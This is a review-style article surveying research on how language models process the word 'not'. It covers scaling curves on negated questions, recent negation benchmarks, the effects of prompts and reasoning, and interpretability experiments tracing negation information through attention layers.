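For a fixed n, more knowledge (a higher a) lowers the score when n is below 0.5, makes no difference at 0.5, and raises the score above that. But the score can start to rise before n reaches 0.5 if n is increasing too. For example, if a goes from 0.8 to 0.85 while n goes from 0.1 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.26 to 0.36, which is still below chance.

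This gives inverse scaling if a grows with size while n stays low, and a U-shaped curve if n starts to rise within the range of sizes tested. If n is already high in the smallest model, the score rises with size.

Zhang and colleagues measured each skill separately. Without the negation, the four GPT-3 models answered 44, 47, 61 and 76 per cent of the questions correctly, from smallest to largest. To measure the second skill, they showed a model two sentences, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", and asked whether they were the same or different. The largest GPT-3 model scored 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, but 83 per cent when the prompt first explained that negated sentences differ from the originals. Zhang and colleagues describe the second skill as following an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then rising steeply. The individual scores fit that curve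 less neatly, since the second-largest GPT-3 model scored 22 per cent without the explanation.

Telling two sentences apart is also much easier than reversing an answer. Two later models from OpenAI, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, told the sentences apart 95 and 99 per cent of the time, and answered 94 and 95 per cent of the original questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues rescale the first pair of figures so that guessing counts as zero, which gives values for n of 0.90 and 0.98. The formula then gives NeQA scores of about 85 and 93 per cent, but the models scored 56 and 71. Zhang and colleagues intended the formula to explain the shape of the curves, not to predict exact scores. Still, errors of more than 20 points suggest that these models often detected the "not" without reversing their answers.

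### Better prompts and more training

The same models could produce very different curves depending on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared asking the question alone with adding a hint or worked examples. The hint told the model to choose the wrong answer to the original question if there was a negation. The worked examples showed how to answer the question without the negation and then take the other option. The table gives accuracy in per cent, from the smallest model to the largest. The GPT-3 Text Series, a set of OpenAI models with further training on human demonstrations or feedback, instead ends with the most recent model, and the table omits its smallest.

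| Series | Bare question | With hint | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 54, 54, 36, 33 | 55, 47, 35, 51 | 48, 48, 53, 65 |
| GPT-3 Text Series | 53, 48, 31, 56, 71 | 51, 48, 49, 88, 86 | 45, 47, 89, 98, 98 |
| Cohere | 44, 44, 38, 38 | 40, 39, 44, 43 | 47, 47, 75, 75 |
| Jurassic | 59, 49, 49 | 58, 48, 44 | 49, 53, 51 |

When given only the bare question, GPT-3 models do worse as they get larger (inverse scaling). As the prompt gives more help, accuracy first falls and then rises with size (a U shape), and with still more help it simply rises. The Text Series models show the U shape even with the bare question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger prompts and stronger model families both let models start applying the negation at a smaller size.

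The table supports this better for some model series than for others. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so it has a sampling error of about 5 points, and the Jurassic scores with worked examples could all result from guessing. The questions also came from subsets in which larger models clearly did better without the negation, so the trends are steeper than in the full dataset of 1,718 questions. Some questions are also strange. For example, "The capital of Azerbaijan is not?" has the answer choices "baku" and "kidnapped".

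The upturn in the Text Series may also be due more to training than to scale. It comes from text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained differently from text-davinci-001 and whose sizes it had not published. PaLM is better evidence that size mattered. When Wei and colleagues gave it one worked example with reasoning, its scores rose with size, from 53.7 per cent for the smallest model to 89.0 per cent for the largest. With the same example but no reasoning, the largest model scored only 61.7 per cent.

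Solved examples without reasoning could lower accuracy further. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell to 22 per cent for the largest GPT-3 model and to 8 per cent for the two largest Cohere models, which means the Cohere models chose the original answer almost every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models learned the format of the task from the examples but didn't learn to reverse the answer. Written reasoning supplies that missing step, so the high scores in the last column show that a model can follow the procedure in writing, but not that it carries out the same steps internally when it has to answer at once.

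Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more exposure to negation could move the turning point. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review "does suggest" or "does not suggest" that the film is good or bad. After one pass through the data, larger models did worse on negated statements when 0.01 per cent of the statements were negated. At 0.1 per cent, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1 per cent larger models did better. Training for three passes had a similar effect to adding more negations. They argue that because training reduces the average error, a model learns common sentences first and rare negated ones later.

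This doesn't conflict with BERT's failure on Kassner and Schütze's artificial language, because the GPT-2 models only had to learn one fixed phrase, while BERT had to infer unseen sentences. The form of the negation also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues found no clear inverse scaling in GPT-3 when the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or a change from "can" to "cannot". They suspected the reason was that these forms replace a word instead of adding one, but didn't test the idea.

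### Dips without a "not"

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found U-shaped curves outside negation tasks too. They ran 56 models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out among smaller models, so overall accuracy stayed flat until both groups began to improve. Wu and Lo offer this as an explanation for abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models.

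They measured difficulty by how little probability the smaller models gave to the right answer, so the low starting point on hard questions is partly a result of how they grouped the questions. But they found similar patterns in five other datasets, including one on arithmetic, so a U-shaped curve is not by itself a sign of trouble with negation.

One of Wu and Lo's hard questions contains a negation: "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The right answer is D (from cold to hot without external energy). Wu and Lo report that small models gave D an average probability of only 0.18 and gave C (from hot to cold without external energy) 0.29. C would be right if the question had no "doesn't", so they conclude that the models overlooked the negation.

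The other two options make this less convincing. Option B, that heat doesn't "ever" flow from cold to hot, also got 0.29, while its counterpart A, from hot to cold, got 0.24. So the models favoured the direction that ignores the negation in one pair of options and the direction that respects it in the other. The totals for each direction are 0.53 for hot to cold and 0.47 for cold to hot, which looks more like uncertainty than a consistent failure to process "doesn't".

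### An easier task learned first

McKenzie and colleagues and Wei and colleagues explain the NeQA results in much the same way. The real task contains an easier distractor task that gives the wrong answer. Here the distractor task is to answer the question as if it had no "not". Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distractor task, so they choose "dog". Larger models may eventually learn the real task. Wei and colleagues call this speculative and didn't test it experimentally.

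The below-chance scores fit this account well. They show that the models learned the original answer before they learned to reverse it reliably, and that this knowledge drove the wrong choices. They don't show where the reversal failed, because any of the failures that could make a model complete "A robin is not a ___" with "bird" would produce the same wrong letter here, and so the same low n.

Later results show that n can be a misleading description of what happens inside a model. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues compared the average logit of a group of right answers with that of a group of wrong answers. Llama-3.1 gave the right group the higher average on 95.5 per cent of the original prompts but only 54.6 per cent of the negated ones. With these figures, the formula gives an n of about 0.55, as if the negation had no effect in nearly half of the cases. But the model's sensitivity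 was 98.8 per cent, which means the negation moved the scores in the right direction almost every time.

The formula also assumes that knowing an answer doesn't affect the chance of reversing it. But *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that six open models repeated their original answer under negation more often when they were more confident in it. This is a correlation across questions, but it suggests that knowledge may make an answer harder for "not" to overturn, as well as removing lucky errors.

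### Does size still hurt?

More recent tests don't show that larger models generally do worse on negated text questions, though they don't always do better either. Yoon and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models from 4 to 27 billion parameters and found that larger models changed their answers under negation more often on average, although the 12-billion model did worse than the smallest on one of the six benchmarks. They counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly, which leaves out the lucky errors that made small models look better on NeQA. Their measure is therefore closer to n than to a NeQA score.

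Models that answer questions about images show more irregular trends. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested 20 of them on 7,379 negated two-choice questions. They saw "a hint of" a U shape, most clearly in the Cambrian and VILA families, and explained it with the same two skills as in the NeQA work. Even the best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored only 72.7 per cent on the negated questions, down from 92.2 per cent on the originals. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) reports that, on satellite and aerial images, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL clearly beat the 8-billion version on both negation tasks. This is weak evidence of inverse scaling, because it compares only two neighbouring sizes and the models may differ in more than size.

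*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) compares three sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions and doesn't write text. It finds that the larger ones are better at ordinary image retrieval but don't meaningfully close the gap on negated multiple-choice items.

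## How often do current models still ignore "not"?

Yoon and colleagues tested eight models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The rate also depends heavily on what the model has to do with the negation. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40 per cent of cases in Yoon's test, but made no mistakes in a September 2026 test of reasoning with rules that contain "not".

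### Adding "not" to questions from six datasets

Yoon and colleagues built their prompt pairs from six existing datasets. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts about the world, such as capitals and occupations. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds contain questions about invented people, so a model has to find the answer in accompanying documents. GQA and PTR contain questions about images. Most of the prompts are questions, but those from RippleEdits are unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is".

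A program found the relation each prompt asks about and negated it in up to four ways. For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not", "What isn't", "What is never" and "What is by no means the capital of India?". This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna checked that each negated version was grammatical, had one clear reading and negated the whole question instead of part of it. It rejected 17 per cent, mostly because they didn't negate the whole question. "Never" accounted for 84 per cent of those failures, because "never the capital" also refers to time. The test set contains 52,743 of the remaining 105,048 pairs.

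The evaluation has three steps, and only cases that pass one step go on to the next:

1. Original accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Answer change is the share of those correct cases in which the model gives a different answer to the negated question.
3. Category preservation is the share of the changed answers that are still the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks for a capital.

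The table gives the results in per cent. Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their averages cover only the four text datasets. The third column gives every model's average on those four datasets, calculated from the separate scores.

| Model | Original accuracy | Answer change, text only | Answer change, all | Category preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
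| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 45.5 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 42.4 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 56.5 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

The rates behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 74 per cent of cases on GQA but 35 per cent on SynthWorlds. SynthWorlds counts as much in the average as PopQA, although it has 840 of the 105,048 pairs and PopQA has 37,426. The models also answered different questions correctly to begin with, so no two rates in the table cover quite the same questions.

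No model changed its answer in more than 43 per cent of cases on SynthWorlds, even though the people in SynthWorlds are invented. Models can evidently repeat an answer they have just found in a document, as well as one they learned in training. But Gemma 3-27B changed 70 per cent of its answers on PhantomWiki, so negation isn't always this hard when the facts are invented.

GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, including its own. To check its judgements, three of the researchers labelled a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers. Their majority verdict on whether an answer was a repetition matched Luna's in 98 per cent of 102 cases. Luna came fourth of the eight models, so there is no obvious sign that judging its own answers helped it.

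### A different answer of the right kind

Models that change their answer when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" nearly always name another city, although "a bicycle" would also be strictly correct. They appear to treat the negated question as a request for the same kind of thing, with one answer excluded. BERT, by contrast, often completed "The capital of X is not" with words such as "listed". When the questions it had answered correctly were negated, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different answer of the right kind about 58 per cent of the time.

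Category preservation is the least certain of the three measures. The researchers and Luna agreed on 85 per cent of these judgements, in a comparison of only 39 answers. The measure also excludes cases in which a model repeats itself.

Neither answer change nor category preservation tests whether the new answer is true. Luna compared the model's two answers and was instructed in the third step to ignore factual correctness. Suppose a model gives "politician" as a person's occupation, then answers "lawyer" when asked what the occupation is not. If the person was both, the second answer is wrong but passes both steps. Yoon and colleagues guarded against this in PhantomWiki by keeping only questions with a single correct answer, but they describe no such rule for the other datasets. Answer change may therefore overstate how well models handle negation on questions with several correct answers.

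### Confident answers and favourite answers

The six open models tended to repeat their more confident answers, though the strength and shape of this tendency varied across models. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer.

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, found a similar pattern with well-known subjects. They measured an answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, and calculated the share of all questions that a model first answered correctly and then answered the same way under negation. This share increased with popularity, most of all in Llama 3.1, where it was 31 percentage points higher for the most popular quarter of answers than for the least popular quarter. Part of the increase could be because a model that knows more about popular subjects has more correct answers to repeat.

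The other regularity is that when models do change their answer under negation, they tend to give one particular answer especially often, a preference that Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. Suppose a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country. This is correct for Spain, India and nearly every other country, but wrong for France.

Models did worse when the original answer was also the favourite. Yoon and colleagues report that Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 34 per cent of these cases and 53 per cent of the rest. The rate was lower for favourites in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers identified favourites. They took each model's most frequent answer to the negated test questions, so an answer that a model often repeated was more likely to count as its favourite. But their experiments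 on the models' neurons also suggest that models prefer certain answers largely regardless of which one they have to exclude.

Negation bias also makes the successes harder to interpret. A model that answered every negated question about capitals with "Paris" would change its answer for every country except France, without using any information about the other capitals. Gemma 3-12B was far less repetitive. Its most frequent answer within a category made up on average about 9 per cent of its responses on PopQA and 20 per cent on the other datasets. Still, a changed answer doesn't show that the model used the original answer to determine what to avoid.

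### Might a person say "Madrid" too?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so someone who reads the question might assume that the "not" is a typo and reply "Madrid", even though they understand what "not" means. A model trained to be helpful might do the same. Gubelmann and Handschuh made a similar objection to the tests on BERT.

Yoon and colleagues didn't test this possibility. They instructed Luna to judge "grammaticality, not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", and the three researchers who checked a sample of 240 questions applied the same criteria. The researchers nearly always agreed that the questions were grammatical and had a clear meaning, but this doesn't show how people would answer them. The paper reports no human answers to the negated questions, so the models' repetition rates can't be compared with a human rate.

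The tested models' instructions also matter, because a sentence saying that the "not" was intentional could rule out the typing-error reading. A chance to reason in writing could also help the models notice the negation. The paper includes the judge's prompts but not the tested models' prompts, and it doesn't say whether the models could reason before they answered. The open models probably answered immediately, because the experiments on their activations treat the first token after the prompt as the start of the answer. It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did too.

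Both explanations predict the link with confidence. If a strong original answer is hard for "not" to overturn, models should repeat their most confident answers most often. The typing-error explanation predicts the same pattern, because "not" looks most like a mistake when the question without it has an obvious answer. Negation bias fits the typing-error explanation less well, since a model that disregarded "not" as a mistake shouldn't do so more often when the original answer happened to be the one it favoured.

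Luna repeated its original answer in about half of the relevant cases, even though, as a checker for the benchmark, it had judged that the negation in every question had a clear target. It could apparently interpret the "not" when asked about it, at least with instructions that explained the dataset's purpose. Its repetitions could therefore reflect an assumption about what the questioner wanted, or a failure to use that ability when answering the questions.

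Models also fail on prompts in which the negation has an obvious purpose. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1 often preferred the wrong answers to prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the right answer is clearly some other animal. Multiple-choice exams often include questions about which option is not correct, and some models do very badly on these. The typing-error explanation may account for some of the repetition in Yoon and colleagues' results, but probably not all of it.

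### The same facts in four formats

Kim and colleagues tested how much the format matters. They took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting web pages, and turned each into four tasks. For the capital of China, the negated versions were:

- a yes-or-no question, "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?"
- a multiple-choice question, "What is not the capital of China?", with Beijing among the options
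- a gap to fill, "[MASK] is not the capital of China."
- the question "What is not the capital of China?" with no options

The yes-or-no question is worded oddly to avoid an ambiguity. Someone who understands both "Is Beijing the capital of China?" and "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" can answer "yes" to each, so repeating "yes" would not be an error.

Most of the four models in the main experiment date from 2024. The table shows the percentage of its initially correct answers that each model repeated. Each figure is Kim and colleagues' repetition score divided by the model's accuracy on the original questions, which makes it comparable with 100 minus the answer change rate.

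| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Gap to fill | No options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46 | 71 | 57 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 70 | 51 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55 | 35 | 60 | 31 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of the four models in two formats and the highest in the other two. Llama 3.1 repeated itself far more often with a list of options than without one, although the list contained several correct answers. A single figure for how often a model ignores "not" would not show these differences between formats.

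In Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3.1-8B repeated 57 per cent of its correct answers on PopQA and 71 per cent on average. In Kim and colleagues' test, its rate without answer options was 39 per cent. Any of several differences between the tests could have contributed to the gap. The questions came from different sources, and Kim and colleagues supplied a web page with each one. They also let models write up to 1,024 tokens and sampled the answers with some randomness, whereas Yoon and colleagues took the most probable token at every step.

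Asking a model to reason step by step usually reduced repetition. A model's repetition score is the share of all questions that it first answered correctly and then answered the same way. With the step-by-step instruction, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 53 to 26 per cent in the gap-filling task, but GPT-3.5's score on the yes-or-no questions rose from 31 to 35 per cent. Training a model to reason had a larger effect. After further training on 1,000 examples of reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's score on questions without options fell from 47 to 17 per cent, though its accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 89 to 86 per cent. If the models in Yoon and colleagues' test answered without reasoning first, the test's results probably overstate how often the same models would fail after reasoning.

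### Verdicts, searches and warnings

A test can avoid open-ended questions by asking the model to judge whether a sentence is true or false. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero et al., 2023) provides about 400,000 sentences for this purpose, about two thirds of which contain a negation. It reports that models relied on superficial cues, and that fine-tuning helped but did not fully solve the problem.

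In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) used the dataset's test set of about 90,000 sentences to see whether a warning in the prompt would improve accuracy. In different prompts, they told the model to pay attention to negation and to distractors (sentences that don't make sense), pointed out words such as "not", "no" and "never", or told the model that it was an expert on negation. The best prompt raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 66.9 to 68.6 per cent. IBM's Granite-3.0-2B improved from 57.8 to 60.9 per cent.

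The gains looked much larger on sentences that the dataset negates using distractors. Granite's accuracy on these rose from 7 to 32 per cent when the prompt pointed out negative words. But 7 per cent is far below chance, so a prompt could raise the score just by making the model choose the other verdict more often. Qwen1.5-1.8B's results suggest that this can happen, because the same prompt raised its accuracy on distractor sentences from 4 to 17 per cent while its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 54 to 50 per cent. These are also small, older models, and they could not reason before answering because Barreto and Jana compared only the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.

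Negation also causes problems in other tasks. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural search systems underperform on queries with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy on yes-or-no questions about inferences changes dramatically when a negative prefix replaces "not", even though the meaning stays the same. It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time when the prompt used a simple negation, and every time when it used a compound one.

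Most of this evidence comes from English. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) presents two datasets that would allow a comparison across English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. The datasets test whether a model can tell if one text follows from another, using pairs of examples that differ in negation.

### Rules that leave no doubt about "not"

Recent models do best when a prompt states exactly what "not" means. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of logical rules in plain language and asked whether a certain conclusion held. In these rules, "not f" means that f can't be established, which leaves room for disagreement about what follows when rules form a loop. For example, the rules "e is true if f is not true" and "f is true if e is not true" allow either e or f to be true, but not both, and don't determine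 which.

Whether e holds then depends on how one reads the rules. It holds on a "credulous" reading, because it is true in at least one consistent outcome, but not on a "skeptical" reading, which requires it to be true in all of them. A third reading, the well-founded semantics, makes e undefined. On a fourth, which tries to prove each statement step by step, the search never ends. Bao and colleagues named one reading in each prompt and used logic software to determine the correct answer.

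Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 of these prompts correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 94.8 per cent, with nearly all of its errors on the well-founded reading. It correctly found that the loop was undefined but then treated the undefined value as false. Three open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, scored between 31 and 74 per cent on the different readings, and changing the order of the rules affected their answers in more than half of the cases. These three are older than the two models with perfect scores, so the gap doesn't show how current open models would do.

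Claude Sonnet 5 took both this test and Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, and the results show that it can reason with "not" in some settings even though it often fails to reject a capital city. The absence of stored facts can't fully explain the difference, because the model changed only 35 per cent of its answers about the invented people in SynthWorlds. Bao and colleagues' prompts also defined the negation and asked for a verdict, so the model had no familiar answer to repeat. When they inspected its written reasoning, it appeared to have applied the stated reading correctly. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee success, though, since DeepSeek-R1-32B, also a reasoning model, scored only 31 per cent on the well-founded reading.

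## Where does the information from "not" travel inside the network?

When a current model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", information about "not" has probably still reached the final position, where the model chooses its answer, in most cases. Zhou and colleagues measured sensitivities of at least 95 per cent in all six models they tested, and the scores couldn't have changed if the information had never arrived.

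Information from "not" could reach the final position in two ways. An attention head there could read "not" directly and reverse an answer that the model has already formed. Or the activations at the words after "not" could first encode the negation, and heads at the final position could then read it from those words. Information in these models moves only forwards through the text, so "not" can change the activations at "the capital of Spain" but not those at "What is".

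### Decoding "not" at the negated phrase

Zhou and colleagues began with the negated phrase itself, such as "amphibian" in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". If attention heads copy information about "not" to this position, the activation there should differ from the one in the original prompt in a consistent way. They tested this as follows:

1. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the phrase, at every layer, for both prompts in each pair.
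2. On nine tenths of the data, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each layer's activations to two numbers. PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, without knowing which points come from negated prompts.
3. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then found the direction in this two-dimensional space that best separates original from negated prompts. They kept the direction from the layer where the separation was clearest.
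4. They projected the activations from all layers onto this direction and fitted a classifier for each layer.
5. They tested the classifiers on the remaining tenth of the data, and repeated the procedure ten times with a different tenth each time.

In its standard form for two groups, LDA computes the direction

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average positions of the two groups and S describes how widely the points scatter within each group. The inverse of S gives less weight to directions in which the points scatter widely for reasons unrelated to negation.

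In Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, accuracy was close to perfect by layer 4. Plots of later layers show the activations for "not amphibian" shifted from those for "amphibian" in roughly the same direction as in other pairs. Zhou and colleagues think it's plausible that the activation is just a vector for "not" added to a vector for the phrase. Such a sum doesn't yet distinguish the animals that fit from those that don't, so later layers would still have to compute that.

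High decoding accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The same was true of the traces of negation in earlier studies. Attention heads mix information from earlier words all the time, and a classifier might detect "really" before "an amphibian" just as easily. In the paper's example, the original prompt has "indeed" where the negated prompt has "not", so the classifier could be detecting either word. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene in its activations.

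### Blocking attention in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues ran that test at the final position. They applied their mild form of ablation, which limits the final token's attention to itself and the first token, in a small window of layers. They moved the window through the network and measured negative accuracy after each move. They held the attention weights fixed in the other layers, which stopped later heads from compensating by attending to other tokens. They again compared groups of right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't depend on a single word such as "dog".

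Blocking attention in a window centred around layer 14 sharply reduced Llama 3.1-8B's negative accuracy. If heads in these layers had brought only "amphibian" to the final position, without the negation, blocking them should have made "frog" less likely and improved the score. They must therefore bring something that helps the model prefer the right animals. Blocking attention around layer 17 did improve the score, which suggests that some heads there make the original answer more likely. Blocking it much later made almost no difference. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern, with the important attention again in the middle layers.

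A second test, path patching, gave matching results. Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention outputs in the window with those from the original prompt and counted how often a right answer became wrong. An answer could have changed in this test because the model lost information about the negation or because the inserted outputs pushed it towards "frog". Blocking attention avoids the second possibility because it inserts nothing from another prompt.

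Neither test identifies which words the heads around layer 14 read from, because blocking cuts off nearly the whole prompt at once and path patching replaces the attention layer's entire output.

### Through the words that name the relation

Yoon and colleagues separated the routes by splitting the attention output according to where it came from. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", they distinguished the cue, the words that name the relation ("the capital of"), the word that determines the original answer ("Spain"), the final token and all other tokens. A head's output is a sum of contributions from the positions it attends to. They could therefore replace the contribution from one group and leave the rest alone:

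o′ = o − c + c*

Here o is the output of the attention layer at the receiving position, c is the part that comes from the chosen group of words, and c* is the corresponding part from the other prompt in the pair.

To measure the effect, they used the gap g between the log-probabilities of the alternative and original answers:

shift = (g_negated − g_patched) / (g_negated − g_original)

A shift of 0 means that the replacement did not change the gap, and a shift of 1 means that it moved the gap back to its value for the original prompt. Suppose the gap is 2 for the negated prompt and −4 for the original. If a replacement lowers it from 2 to 0.5, the shift is 1.5 / 6, or 25 per cent.

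The main experiment used Gemma 3-12B, which has 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47. It covered 1,540 pairs in which the model had switched to a suitable alternative. Each replacement covered four consecutive layers. The table shows the largest shift for each path.

| Path | Layers | Shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue to final position | not stated | 1.3 |
| Cue to relation words | 8–11 | 15.1 |
| Relation words to final position | 22–25 | 21.9 |
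| Other words to final position | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| "Spain" to final position | 28–31 | 15.6 |

The direct path from "not" to the final position has very little effect, which is evidence against a simple switch that reads "not" at the final position and flips the answer. Instead, information about the negation moves early to the relation words, then from them and other words to the final position about 14 layers later. The effect of "Spain" comes last and mostly reflects a change in how strongly the final position attends to it, so it is part of the process that changes the answer after the negation information arrives.

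The evidence for this route has gaps. Each row comes from a separate intervention, so the percentages can't be added together. Yoon and colleagues caution that the peaks "do not identify a unique sequential circuit". They didn't test whether blocking the path from "not" to "the capital of" removes the later effect of "the capital of" on the final position. That result would link the two steps directly. The "other words" affect the final position as much as the relation words do, so the relation words can't be the only ones carrying the information from "not".

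Word order also limits where information from "not" can travel. In "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", a prompt from RippleEdits, the relation comes before the cue, so "not" can't pass information to "occupation". The averages cover all six datasets and don't show which route the negation takes in prompts like this one.

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, another 2026 study, supports the general picture. According to its abstract, the study used causal interventions on pairs of factual prompts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and found that the models first integrate negation into information about the relation, then pass the result to the final position in middle-to-late layers. The study explicitly rejects a standalone late switch and also finds that attention to the subject (here "Spain") falls. The abstract gives no layer numbers or effect sizes, so a closer comparison with Yoon and colleagues'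 results isn't possible.

### A shared shift at the final position

The information about negation that reaches the final position could already specify an alternative, such as "Paris", or it could be a general signal that later layers have to turn into an answer. To find out which, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the activation for each original prompt from the activation for its negated counterpart. If the difference specified an alternative, it should vary with the question.

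The differences pointed in much the same direction. At layer 22, their average cosine similarity to the mean difference was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Comparing each difference with the mean makes them look somewhat more alike than comparing them with each other. If they were all equally long, the average similarity between pairs would be about 0.73. Each difference could also carry content specific to its question, because a vector with a cosine of 0.853 to the mean still has a part at right angles to the mean that is about half as long as the vector itself.

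Yoon and colleagues then tested whether the shared direction affects the answer. They computed the mean difference d from training examples and subtracted it from the final position's activation h in other negated prompts:

h′ = h − βd

The number β sets the strength of the subtraction, with 1 being the normal size. In Gemma 3-12B, the subtraction had the most effect around layer 25, where it restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. At layer 24 it did so in 41.8 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent without any subtraction. Changing this one position also moved the outputs of later attention and MLP layers back towards those for the original prompt. Yoon and colleagues therefore call the shared direction the negation signal.

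A shared direction, like a fixed change to the logits, can't by itself specify which capital to avoid. But this shift happens about halfway through the network, so later layers can still combine it with information about the country.

The subtraction probably failed in at least half of the cases because it changes only the final position, so later heads can still read the negation from "the capital of". Some of the shared shift may also have little to do with negation. Inserting a different word, such as "really", could also produce a consistent shift by making the question unusual, but Yoon and colleagues don't report results for this.

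The effect is much weaker in some other models. In Gemma 3-4B, subtraction at layer 18 raised the share of original answers from 13.8 to 40.1 per cent. Subtraction at layer 24 raised it only from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B and left it at about 20 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B. Layer 24 was a poor choice for these two models, since the score gap moved most at layer 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama.

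A follow-up test on PopQA and RippleEdits used earlier layers and repeated the subtraction while the model wrote its answer. The gap moved back by 32.3 per cent in Gemma 3-12B, 29.4 per cent in Gemma 3-4B, 21.0 per cent in Llama and 5.0 per cent in Qwen. A single shared direction therefore accounts for a substantial part of the effect in Gemma and Llama, but little of it in Qwen.

### Attention heads in GPT-2 Small

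Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, report that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 handle negation in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They created 12,000 sentence pairs and ran their main experiments on sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". Their measure, the Negation Effect Score (NES), compares the probability of the same target word after the two prompts:

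NES = log P(target | original prompt) − log P(target | negated prompt)

The paper counts a negative score as success and a positive one as failure. This seems backwards when the target is the original answer, because "Paris" should become less likely after "The capital of France is not", which makes the score positive. For sentences about capitals, the average score was 2.04, so negation typically made the target about 7.7 times less likely. The paper reports this as a 100 per cent failure rate. A positive score doesn't prove success either, because almost any specific word may become less likely after "is not".

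To locate the heads, Al Mofael and colleagues inserted attention outputs from the original prompt into the negated one. This raised the score, with the largest effects coming from heads such as head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. They interpret the increase as a drift towards the affirmative reading. But the insertion doesn't change the target's probability after the original prompt, so a higher score means that the target became even less likely after the negated prompt. Restoring the affirmative reading should have made the target more likely and lowered the average score towards zero from its starting value, which was 0.96 for sentences about abilities.

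Switching off the heads also raised the score on these sentences. On xNot360, an external set of 360 sentence pairs, it lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755. That corresponds to a change of less than 1 per cent in the target's probability, in the opposite direction. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads behave differently in natural text, but leave this for future work.

The "rescue" experiment doesn't resolve the problem. A rescue would normally put back what the ablation removed, to check that the behaviour returns. Al Mofael and colleagues instead inserted the heads' outputs from the affirmative prompt, and on their own sentences this moved the score further from its starting value. They say the procedure tests whether the heads can reintroduce an affirmative bias and isn't meant to restore the baseline.

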